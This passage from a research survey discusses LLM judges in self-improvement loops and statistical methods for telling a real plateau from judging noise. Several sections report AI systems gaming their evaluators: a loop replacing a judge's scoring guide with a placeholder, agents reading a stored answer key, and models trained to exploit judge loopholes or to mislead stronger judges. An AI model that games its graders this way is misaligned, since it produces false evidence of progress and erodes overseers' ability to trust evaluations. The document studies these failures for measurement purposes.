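Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, asked whether models also resist corrections to their own writing. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a given word. For each of 85 drafts that broke an instruction, they found an edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft and a model from another family, which didn't know who had written it, then each accepted or rejected the edit.

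The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the writers didn't clearly reject more fixes than the others did. The comparison isn't clean, because the other models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of fixes depending on whose drafts they saw. The researchers say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

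The two studies are compatible, because a model can accept a correction to a missing word and still overrate a translation whose errors it doesn't detect. Guey and Bougault tested mid-tier models on small, checkable faults, and their result may not hold for essays, where quality is a matter of judgment.

### When the loop finds the judge's weak points

A loop can also exploit errors that nobody had noticed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a model judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One proposal replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving usable ratings, and the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 each time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop accepted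 the change.

In another case, agents passed every test by reading a stored answer key, although their real pass rate was 68%. These faults were in the software around the judge, but agents could find and exploit a judge's own errors in the same way. Wahi's report covers one model family, and a model supplied 39 of the 54 sets of reference ratings for code.

Training a model on a judge's verdicts is a more systematic way to search for the judge's errors. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with a judge as the only source of reward. The judges could see the correct answers, but some still accepted replies that contained only "{" or "Thought process:". A hidden program tracked which answers were right.

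A model can learn such a trick only if it sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would first exploit the trick with the highest exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 1% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 1.5, meaning it fools the judge about 1.5 times per step. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. In only six of those runs, it was also the trick the judge was most likely to accept when it appeared.

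A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Researchers had derived that judge from one that was 93.3% accurate, which the model exploited in only one of three runs.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, because the training method rewards an answer relative to seven others for the same problem. If q is the share of the eight answers that the judge accepts, the strength of the reward for an accepted answer is

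√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

A trick gets a reward of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight answers that the judge accepts, but 0.54 if the judge also accepts five honest answers. A loop that has already learnt to solve its easy problems might therefore be more likely to exploit its judge in later rounds, though Lyu and colleagues didn't test this.

The researchers had planted the tricks by including them in the model's earlier training. When they left the tricks out, the model exploited no judge within 300 steps. The study therefore helps predict which flaw a model will exploit, but not how often ordinary loops go wrong.

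Judges that reason before they give a verdict offer some protection. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models on open-ended tasks and checked them with a separate, trusted judge. Training with reasoning judges produced better models than training with judges that didn't reason. But with enough training, even the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B learnt patterns that misled stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

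### The same judge as guide and grader

If the judge that steers a loop also grades it, the evaluation is circular. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz compares this to defining relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search engine. That engine would get a perfect score however bad its results were. Similarly, a loop that selects the essays its judge likes will score well with that judge, and the curve will show how far the loop has adapted to the judge.

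Checking the judge against people doesn't solve the problem if the check covers only early versions. Suppose a judge agrees with readers about students' original essays, where polish usually accompanies good ideas. After several rounds of selection for polish, polished essays may no longer tend to have good ideas, and the judge can agree with readers less often. Dietz argues that researchers should repeat the human check on current systems in every development cycle.

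A partial remedy is to grade with a judge from outside the loop. In the essay experiment from the first section, Pan and colleagues also used a second copy of GPT-3.5 that was given one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and feedback. Its scores stayed close to the human scores, unlike those of the judge inside the loop. The gap between the in-loop judge's scores and the human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge were given different numbers of earlier drafts.

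The bias also affected some qualities more than others. The judge and the human graders both recorded steady improvement in grammar and punctuation, but the human scores for depth of ideas, detail and style levelled off after one round or fell in the last few. Readers could miss this difference in an overall score, so separate scores can help show what a loop is still improving.

Hiding the history doesn't always prevent bias. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, each model's bias grew even though it was given only the latest translation or feedback. A fresh copy of the same model isn't influenced by the earlier conversation, but it still has the same preferences and gaps in knowledge.

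### Panels that share mistakes

A natural next step is to take a majority vote among judges from different companies, which works well if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether they do. It compares two decision models, which return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already rated.

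The researchers took the 12 most confident errors that Jev, one of the two decision models, made on each of seven sets of ratings. The three language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected share would have been 50.3%. They also repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of Decider's.

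Some of these shared errors may reflect a problem with the human ratings. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several raters, 62 were on texts the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Either way, agreement among judges was weak evidence of agreement with people. On all seven sets, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings. Panels of judges never did significantly better than the best single judge.

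Suppose three judges each misjudge 20% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misjudges about 10.4%. If half of each judge's errors fall on the same 10% of comparisons and the rest are independent, the majority misjudges about 13.1%. With a hundred such judges, the first figure would drop almost to zero, but the second could never fall below 10%.

If those shared errors all favour the newer of two equally good versions, even an enormous panel will give it a win rate of 60%. A panel still helps cancel out individual judges' biases, such as a model's preference for its own family. But when five judges agree that round 4 is better than round 3, their agreement may be much weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

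### When the answers outgrow the judge

Bias can also hide real progress, as when the judge in the first section couldn't check the corrected date. Dietz calls one form of this a knowledge ceiling, because a judge can separate answers only by qualities it recognises.

A model's score can even fall as the model improves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes-or-no questions that a judge marks by comparing each answer with its own. Suppose the judge gets 70 of 100 questions right. Version 0 gives the same answers as the judge, and each of the next three versions corrects ten more mistakes without making new ones. Accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, while the judge's score falls from 100% to 70% because it marks every correction wrong.

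| | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Answers the judge marks as right | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 |

A new version loses a mark for every correction, because the judge still makes the mistake that the version has just fixed. The ranking reverses completely only if later versions keep every answer that the judge gets right and the questions are yes-or-no, so that two wrong answers must be the same. In a more realistic experiment, Dorner and colleagues had Llama-3 70B mark the ten best models on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The judge was 79% accurate itself, and it scrambled the models' order without fully reversing it.

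High average agreement with the truth doesn't rule out such errors. A judge that marks 95% of answers correctly can still overrate one version by five points and underrate the next by five. To guarantee the right order for two versions that differ by two points, the judge must mark more than 99% of each version's answers correctly.

Researchers can use a sample of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it, as a later section explains. Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels the judge then saves. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, even unlimited free verdicts can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

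1/(1 − ρ²)

"Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier" proves that if a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model it grades is right, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels (ρ²) is at most 0.5. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2. If a study without a judge needs 1,000 human labels, a study with such a judge needs at least 500, however many verdicts it collects.

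The result assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50%, and that researchers draw the human labels at random. It covers every unbiased correction method that treats the judge as a black box. Dorner and colleagues also extend the limit to judges that report probabilities, but only for one standard method.

The limit loosens when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could raise the factor to 4. But in the experiments that marked answers right or wrong, the factor exceeded 2 only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

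The theorem does not cover comparisons between late rounds, because a version that wins half its comparisons scores only 50%, and any useful judge will agree with people more often than that. The formula for the factor still applies. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of comparisons and its errors favour neither side, ρ is 0.6, and the judge can save at most 36% of the human labels. At 70% agreement, it can save at most 16%. Agreement is likely to be lowest when two versions are nearly equal.

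## What experiment would tell a real plateau from judging noise?

In the essay example from the first section, a model revised 100 student essays five times. After the second revision, the judge preferred the newer version only about half the time. A true plateau would produce that result, but so would gains too small to measure, improvements the judge doesn't detect, or a loss hidden by the judge's bias. The experiment described here keeps the same loop and adds more essays, judges from outside the loop, and test pairs for which the researchers already know the right answer.

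### Before the first round

Researchers first decide how small a gain they would ignore. Suppose a teacher would pay for three more revisions only if readers preferred version 5 to version 2 at least 55% of the time. The margin is then five percentage points above an even split, for all three revisions combined. Researchers should set both the margin and the starting version before they see the main results. Otherwise they could pick the flattest part of the curve and a margin wide enough to call it a plateau. A pilot with about 30 essays, which they leave out of the main study, can suggest a starting version and show how noisy the verdicts are.

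Every version must come from the same essays, so that an easier or harder set can't change the shape of the curve. The essays should also be new to the loop, since researchers may have tuned its prompts on earlier ones.

A random sample of essays suits the teacher better than a set chosen because the versions clearly differ on them, since a result from specially chosen essays may not hold for ordinary ones. Anand selected prompts in a similar way for a benchmark, keeping the 38 of 71 that best separated five AI systems. In the main study, systems' average scores on these prompts spanned 2.63 points on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.09 points on MT-Bench.

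### Running the chains

Every essay goes through all five rounds, even if the model marks it finished after two. This avoids the problem in the bug-fixing study by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, where the loop stopped on success, so later rounds had fewer and harder bugs. Researchers can still record when the model would have stopped and check whether stopping there would have been wise.

Each essay also gets at least two independent chains, which start from the same original but share no drafts, because one bad edit in round 2 can hold back every later draft. With hundreds of essays, such accidents mostly average out. They don't average out in a loop that retrains a model or rewrites an agent, because each chain produces a single system that answers every prompt. The ceiling seen in a single chain can therefore be misleading, as the widely differing runs in Xiao and colleagues' study showed.

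A separate group of essays can be used to test whether revision beats trying again. The model makes several separate rewrites of the student's original, until it has used as much computation as five rounds of revision. Researchers should measure computation by the text processed rather than the number of drafts, because revision also requires feedback and its prompts grow as drafts pile up. The same selection rule then picks the best rewrite and the best version from the revision chain, and outside judges compare the two. If the rewrites do as well, the early gains came from more attempts rather than from building on earlier drafts.

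The same comparison can start from version 2. The model either continues the chain for three rounds or uses the same amount of compute to make separate revisions of version 2. If neither approach beats version 2, the model may not be able to improve it much with these prompts. If the separate revisions beat version 2 but the chain doesn't, the chain is stuck and the model could still do better.

Such comparisons need enough data. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues included runs in which the agent learned nothing about its previous attempt, and others in which it received its last repair with or without a list of failing tests. They found no significant difference (p = 0.61), but their test had only an 11% chance of detecting a real effect, known as its power. They estimate that reaching 80% power would take seven to nine times as many tasks.

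### Choosing judges and comparisons

The experiment should use judges that did not guide the self-improvement loop, because a loop adapts to its own judge. The judges should also come from different companies, because several copies of one model add little independent judgment. Anand found that one model reached through two different services disagreed with itself only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as distinct models disagreed with each other. Among five models with public weights, judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family.

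Using several judges need not multiply the number of judge calls. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) rotated the judges so that each handled an equal share of the answers. They tested this on MT-Bench with five judges and five judge calls per prompt, and measured how often each method picked a different top model than the full panel did.

| Method | Different top model |
|---|---|
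| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges for one answer per prompt | 27% |
| Five answers per prompt, judges in rotation | 20% |

Rotating judges works because it cancels the differences between their average scores while using each call on a new answer. It can't cancel a bias that all the judges share. The benefit may also be smaller for pairwise verdicts, since a strict judge is equally strict with both essays.

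Before accepting a claim of progress, researchers can require two judges to each find a significant difference in the same direction. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tests this rule against human votes. The rule can't confirm a plateau, because both judges may miss the same improvement.

Each judge sees the newer essay first in a random half of its comparisons. In Anand's pairwise tests, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount afterwards.

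The judges compare neighbouring versions, to find where the gains shrink, and distant ones, to find gains that are too small to see in a single round. Suppose each of ten rounds wins 51% of its comparisons with the round before. In the Bradley–Terry model, each step adds ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, to the strength. If strengths add up, ten steps make 0.4, and the last version beats the first with probability

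1/(1 + exp(−0.4)) = 59.9%

For 80% power, detecting a single 51% step takes about 19,600 verdicts, while detecting the combined gain takes about 200.

For the essays, the main comparison is version 5 against version 2. Researchers could instead estimate the three steps between them and add the results, but the errors would add up too. If each step gets n verdicts, the sum has three times the variance of a single step. Using all 3n verdicts on the direct comparison gives a third of a single step's variance, or one-ninth of the sum's. The direct comparison also doesn't assume that strengths add up across steps. However, distant versions may differ more in length and polish, so any bias towards those features could be larger.

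Researchers send about 200 comparisons from each round to the same judge a second time, with nothing changed. If the two verdicts disagree on 18% of pairs, and every verdict is equally likely to flip, the flip rate is about 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A flip rate that rises from round to round would explain some of the flattening. The repeats must be new calls, not stored responses. Anand could detect stored responses only because the study had logged an identifier for every response.

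Human readers then compare a random sample of pairs from every round without knowing which essay is newer. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Readers alone could rarely confirm a smaller difference. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate among closely matched models on Chatbot Arena was 21.1%, and separating such models took thousands of human judgments no matter how the analysis treated ties.

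Adding judges doesn't remove the need for human readers. On a set of human-rated summaries, Anand went from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items. The judges became much more consistent, with reliability rising from 0.711 to 0.959, but their rank correlation with three experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. If the loop writes programs instead of essays, researchers can replace the readers with executable tests, after confirming that known correct programs pass them.

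### When the right answer is a tie

The simplest control is to have the judge compare an essay with itself. Any winner it names comes from position or chance. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) ran 120 comparisons of this kind in each set-up, 40 with two copies of a text and 80 with two empty or blank answers.

Identical texts are easy to recognise, so researchers also need pairs that differ in wording but not in average quality. They can pair version 2 from one chain with version 2 from another chain of the same essay, which requires no extra texts. One version may be better than the other, but neither chain should win overall. Anand tested pairs of this kind by collecting extra sets of answers from 12 systems. The test's false-positive rate was 2.5%, below its 5% limit.

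Reworded copies test whether judges prefer revised text even when nothing has improved. The model is told to reword version 2 without changing its content, and readers confirm that the copy is no better. If the judges still prefer the copy 54% of the time, a 54% win rate for version 3 over version 2 is no evidence of progress, and a 50% win rate could mean that version 3 is worse.

The copies should change in the same ways as real revisions. *Dark Current* kept the two texts within five words of each other, which removes length bias from the comparison. If real revisions grow by a fifth, some copies should grow by a fifth too. Otherwise, the control won't detect any preference the judge has for longer texts.

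### When one essay is known to be better

A judge can pass all of these tests by calling every pair a tie, so researchers also need pairs in which one essay is better. They take late versions, plant an error in a copy of each, such as a wrong date, a contradiction or an unsupported claim, and ask the judges to compare the copy with the original. Experts should also look for errors that survived all five rounds and correct them in another set of copies. These may be harder for the judges to notice than planted errors, because the loop failed to catch them each time.

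*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, tests judges with planted errors. The test used 120 clean solutions, with one digit changed in 60 and a rule or formula misstated in the other 60. A judge got credit only if it flagged the altered step and accepted the original one, so flagging everything earned no credit. The study also found that judges hardly favoured their own model families, yet in one matching task, excluding one model's solutions, each judge accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps. A judge that is independent of the self-improvement loop can therefore still miss the loop's mistakes.

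*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. When an edit left the meaning alone, the judges kept the same verdict 94.5% of the time. When an edit changed whether the claim was justified, as determined by human annotators, the judges changed their verdicts only 31.9% of the time. A judge that gives consistent verdicts may therefore still miss changes that should alter them.

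Judges also noticed a claim that covered more cases 12 percentage points more often than one that merely sounded more certain. A study should therefore plant several kinds of error, because one that planted only wrong dates might overestimate how well its judges would detect better arguments.

Readers should also compare these pairs to show how large each planted gain is. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) had GPT-4o write flawed answers and rate how hard the flaws were to spot. Those ratings were only weakly related to how well seven judges did (rank correlation of −0.115), so a model's opinion can't replace this check.

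Suppose readers prefer the corrected essay 90% of the time and the judges prefer it 58% of the time. The readers' margin over 50% is 40 points and the judges' margin is 8, so the judges register a fifth of the gain. If that ratio holds for smaller gains, a real improvement of five points would appear as one point in the judges' verdicts. Detecting it would take about 19,600 verdicts instead of 784.

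Both kinds of control also help set the rules on ties. *Dark Current* includes strict instructions that allow a winner only if one answer is materially better. Such instructions could reduce false preferences between equal essays but also hide small improvements. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore treats a tie between equivalent answers as evidence that the judge has resisted a bias, and a tie between answers of moderately different quality as evidence that it has become less able to detect differences in quality.

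### The parallel with drug trials

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no difference between two drugs. Both may work, or the trial may be unable to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one. The FDA, the US drug regulator, calls the ability to do so assay sensitivity, and warns in its guidance on control groups that researchers can't take it for granted. In depression, for example, even well-controlled trials don't regularly show that effective drugs beat a placebo.

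One solution is a trial with three groups, which receive the new drug, an established drug or a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo but the new drug doesn't, the trial can detect a working drug, so the new drug probably doesn't work.

In the essay experiment, the late revisions correspond to the new drug, the corrected essays to the established drug, and the reworded copies to the placebo. A flat curve counts as a plateau only if the same judges detect the deliberate improvements in the corrected essays in the same experiment.

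| Version 5 against version 2 | Reworded copy against version 2 | Corrected essay against flawed copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Corrected essay wins | A plateau, if the study is large enough |
| Even | Even | Even | The judges can't see gains at this level |
| Even | Copy wins | Corrected essay wins | Bias may be hiding a loss |
| Version 5 wins | Copy wins about as often | Corrected essay wins | More polish but no improvement |

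The FDA also points out that researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to run a careful trial than those who hope to find one, because many mistakes can hide a difference. In a plateau study, a weak judge or vague instructions could likewise flatten the curve. But mistakes that only add random noise widen the margin of error, which makes it harder to rule out a gain.

### How many essays, judges and repeats?

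Essays, chains, judges and re-runs all contribute to the error in a measured win rate. If every judge sees every pair, and we leave out interactions between the sources, the variance is

I/n_i + C/(n_i · n_c) + J/n_j + R/(n_i · n_c · n_j · n_r)

Here n_i is the number of essays, n_c the number of chains per essay, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of times each judge repeats a verdict. I, C, J and R are the variances between essays, between chains of the same essay, between judges and between re-runs. In a loop that retrains a model, the second term becomes C/n_c because each chain's model answers every prompt. Adding prompts therefore doesn't reduce that term.

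Suppose there is one judge and one chain per essay, and the judge has a 90% chance of picking the newer version on half of the essays and a 10% chance on the other half. If we combine the first two terms into a single item variance, it is 0.4² = 0.16, and the re-run variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Essays | Verdicts per essay | Total verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |
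| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.7 points |

Doubling the number of essays reduces the error more than repeating every verdict ten times, and takes a fifth as many verdicts. Messing found a similar pattern on a multiple-choice benchmark that needs no judge. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions and, when those ran out, new wordings. For scores on MT-Bench, Anand calculated that the best plan, without repeating any verdicts, was 30 prompts and four judges for 120 judge calls, and 108 prompts and ten judges for 1,080 calls.

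Yagubyan recommends 20 repeats for published comparisons, and Ayyagari recommends at least five. Many repeats make sense for settling the verdict on a particular question, and a few are necessary for measuring a judge's consistency. But a plateau study mainly needs an accurate average over many essays, so it can limit repeats to a sample.

Repeating every verdict is worthwhile if essays are expensive. If a new pair costs k times as much as a verdict, and I is the combined item variance, the best number of verdicts per pair is √(kR/I). With k = 10 and the variances above, this gives √(10 × 0.09/0.16), or about 2.4. The second verdict should come from a different judge with the order swapped, so that it reduces other errors as well as re-run noise.

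Repeats also help if researchers care only about a fixed set of items. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that testing M of N items multiplies the item variance by 1 − M/N, which is zero when M equals N. For a claim about 500 particular pairs of essays, one verdict per pair gives a standard error of 1.3 points, and ten give 0.4. But the teacher wants to know about future essays, which requires a larger sample.

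Differences between judges can limit how small a gap a test can detect, even with more prompts. In Anand's pairwise tests, judges' differing preferences shifted a system's win rate by about 3.3 points (one standard deviation). With one judge and 500 prompts, two systems had to differ by 10.1 points for the test to separate them reliably. Using 805 prompts lowered this threshold only to 9.8 points, while keeping 500 prompts and adding a second judge lowered it to 7.5.

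If late revisions divided judges as much as Anand's systems did, a panel of three would leave an error of 1.9 points no matter how many essays it judged. Revisions by a single model probably divide judges less, since Anand's systems varied widely, but researchers should check. Kishore notes that researchers can treat judges as a fixed set or as a sample of possible judges. The J term disappears if they claim only that these three judges found a plateau, but it stays if they want the claim to hold for other judges.

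### Sample sizes

To detect a win rate that differs from 50% by d, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/d²

verdicts, each on a different essay. For a win rate of 55%, d is 0.05 and the answer is 784. To show that the difference is smaller than a margin m, using an equivalence test, they need about (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.25/m². The last column of the table assumes that 13.6% of verdicts flip at random, which was Yagubyan's average for close pairs.

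| Aim | No flips | 13.6% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a win rate of 60% | 196 | 370 |
| Detect a win rate of 55% | 784 | 1,480 |
| Detect a win rate of 52% | 4,900 | 9,250 |
| Show equivalence within 5 points | 860 | 1,620 |
| Show equivalence within 2 points | 5,350 | 10,100 |

The 2,400 verdicts suggested in the first section would detect a 52% win rate only about half the time, so the table lists twice as many. The equivalence figures assume the two versions are exactly equal. If the newer one's true win rate is 51%, showing the difference is below two points takes about 15,500 verdicts even without flips, because the true value is closer to the margin.

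For the teacher's five-point margin, 1,000 essays with two chains each would be about enough. Suppose the item variance of 0.16 is made up of 0.06 from the essays and 0.10 from the chains. With one verdict per chain, the standard error is √((0.06 + 0.10/2 + 0.09/2)/1,000), or 1.2 points. A 10% flip rate shrinks a true gain of five points to a measured gain of four, so ruling out a true five-point gain with 80% power takes a standard error of about 1.4 points or less. The original 100 essays, with one chain each, would give a standard error of 5 points. For a two-point margin, this design would need about 5,200 essays.

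## How should the results be analysed before calling a plateau?

In an invented example, a model revises essays for four rounds. After each round, a judge compares the new and previous versions of 1,000 essays, once per essay, and must pick a winner each time. The researchers decided in advance that a true win rate between 47% and 53% for the new version would count as no meaningful change.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
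|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the previous version | 62% | 56% | 52% | 51% |
| p-value | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The p-value is the chance of getting a win rate at least as far from 50% as the one observed if the two versions were equally good. By convention, a result is called significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

### The usual mistake

If the last gain isn't significant, that alone doesn't establish a plateau. A result can miss significance because there is no meaningful difference, or because the study is too small to detect one. With 40,000 essays, a win rate of 51% would have a p-value below 0.001, although the improvement would be no larger than at the same win rate with fewer essays. Many researchers would still treat a non-significant gain as a plateau, a misreading that *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls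 one of the most widespread in science.

Rising p-values are misleading for the same reason, so the ones Dewri cited for GIER don't show a plateau. With a fixed sample size, p-values rise whenever gains shrink, even if every gain is real. With 4,000 essays per round, the third round's p-value would be 0.01 instead of 0.21.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the change is at least as large as the margin, and checks whether the data rule this out. The usual method uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the true win rate could be 53% or more, and the other whether it could be 47% or less. If researchers reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they can conclude that the change is smaller than the margin.

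An equivalent check is whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. For the last round, the standard error is √(0.51 × 0.49/1,000), or 1.58 points, and the interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from 48.4% to 53.6%. The upper end is above the margin's limit of 53%, so the round may have brought a gain that matters. If 4,000 essays gave the same win rate, the interval would run from 49.7% to 52.3%, which would support a plateau with a three-point margin but not with a two-point margin.

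Each round can then receive one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Level within the margin | The 90% interval lies inside the margin |
| Improving | Not level, and the 95% interval lies above 50% |
| Declining | Not level, and the 95% interval lies below 50% |
| Unresolved | None of the above |

With 1,000 essays, the first two rounds count as improving and the last two as unresolved. With 4,000, the third round counts as improving, since its 95% interval runs from 50.5% to 53.5%, and the fourth counts as level. A level round can still bring a real gain. With 40,000 essays, the fourth round's interval would run from 50.6% to 51.4%, which would show an improvement too small for these researchers to care about.

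The margin applies to a whole stretch of rounds, not to each round separately. If version 3 beats version 2 in 52% of comparisons and version 4 beats version 3 in 51%, the Bradley–Terry model implies that version 4 beats version 2 in 53.0%. That is at the margin, so collecting more essays wouldn't establish a plateau across both rounds.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the equivalence margin in advance, based on the smallest effect worth caring about. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of three points on a 100-point scale, partly because annotators typically disagreed by more than that, and also reported results for margins of five and seven. Annotators' disagreement shows how hard a difference is to see in one text, but a small average gain over thousands of texts may still be worth having.

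Researchers often don't state an equivalence margin in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one shrunk to run more cheaply) performed as well as the original, and none had stated one. Singh also analysed 1,707 published comparisons on tests with answer keys, using a two-point margin. In about 71% of them, the data showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

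In 145 of those comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they got different questions right. Similarly, if a round of self-improvement fixes 9% of the answers and breaks another 9%, accuracy stays flat, but a better rule for choosing which revisions to keep might still produce gains. Researchers should therefore report how many answers each round fixed and how many it broke.

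### One model for all the verdicts

The intervals above assume one judge, one chain per essay and no preference for either position. A hierarchical Bradley–Terry model can account for all of these at once. The chance that judge j prefers the newer version is

P(newer wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

x = γ_j · (s_t − s_(t−1) + u + v) + β_j · o

s_t is the average strength of the versions from round t. u is how much more than average this essay gained in the round, and v is the corresponding quantity for this chain. The essay's overall quality cancels because both versions come from the same essay. γ_j is the judge's sensitivity to quality, β_j is its bias toward the version shown first, and o is +1 if the newer version came first and −1 if it came second.

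The model is hierarchical because it treats the values of u and v as draws from distributions whose spread it also estimates. If an essay has only two verdicts and the newer version won both, the model pulls the estimate towards the average for all essays instead of setting that version's win rate at 100%. Since the researchers set their margin in win rates, they then convert the strengths back to win rates by averaging the predictions over essays, chains and both orders.

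*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of judge sensitivity (γ) ranging from 0.046 to 3.51 in one panel of eight judges. If one answer is stronger by 0.5, the most sensitive judge picks it 85% of the time and the least sensitive picks it 51% of the time. The least sensitive judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first answer more than 99% of the time in the *OSCAR* data.

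In their simulations, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which gives every judge the same γ, produced 95% intervals that narrowed around the wrong values as data accumulated, so they contained the true strengths less and less often. The judge-aware model's intervals stayed close to 95% coverage.

On Chatbot Arena prompts, with ten model judges, estimating γ raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first. But GPT-4's estimated strength was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21, so the data don't show which was better.

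The method has two weaknesses in a plateau study. A judge gets a high γ for agreeing with the whole panel's ranking, so if most judges favour polish, those that favour it most may get more weight. And if all the versions are equally good, γ has no effect on the verdicts, so researchers can't estimate it from the data. They therefore need some pairs that differ in quality, such as early rounds or the corrected essays from the previous section.

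Analysts can add terms for other biases. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) does this for GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. Its estimates imply that when two answers are equally good, one from GPT-4's own model family would beat one from another family about 60% of the time, and an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 54% of the time. Both biases are larger than the three-point margin in the example.

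But a length term can give false confidence. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that if every answer has its own strength, comparisons alone can't separate quality from a judge's preference for some fixed feature of the answers. Suppose a longer version wins 60% of its comparisons with a shorter one, a difference in strength of 0.41. That difference could come from quality, length or any mix of the two, and every split predicts the same verdicts.

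The software still returns an estimate, because it assumes that quality is unrelated to length. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split between quality and length. Position bias is easier to measure, because researchers can show the same pair in both orders. To measure length bias, they need the same content at two lengths, which the reworded copies from the previous section can provide.

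### Resample essays, not verdicts

Suppose each essay in the last round gets five verdicts and the win rate is still 51%. Verdicts on the same essay tend to agree, so the 5,000 verdicts are not independent. With the variances from the previous section, 0.16 between items and 0.09 between re-runs, the standard error is √((0.16 + 0.09/5)/1,000), or 1.33 points. The 90% interval runs from 48.8% to 53.2%, and the round is unresolved. Treating the verdicts as independent would give an interval from 49.8% to 52.2%, and the round would wrongly count as level.

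The bootstrap can account for this without a formula. The researchers draw 1,000 essays at random from their 1,000, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. Whenever they draw an essay, they include all of its chains, rounds and verdicts. They then recalculate the win rate, repeat the procedure about 2,000 times, and take the range of the middle 90% of the win rates.

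The rounds must stay together because neighbouring comparisons share a version. If version 3 of an essay happens to be bad, round 3 looks worse than it should and round 4 looks better.

The right unit to resample depends on the study. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) resamples whole groups of cases first, then cases within each group. In a loop that retrains a model, every chain answers the same prompts, so researchers should resample chains and prompts separately and use the verdicts for each combination. With only three chains, the result will be crude however many prompts they answer.

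Items can also share a source, as when several essays answer the same assignment. In *JudgeSense* (2026), 250 search results for judging came from only 50 topics. Resampling topics instead of single results didn't change that study's conclusions, but it can matter more elsewhere. If m items share each source and their results have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of

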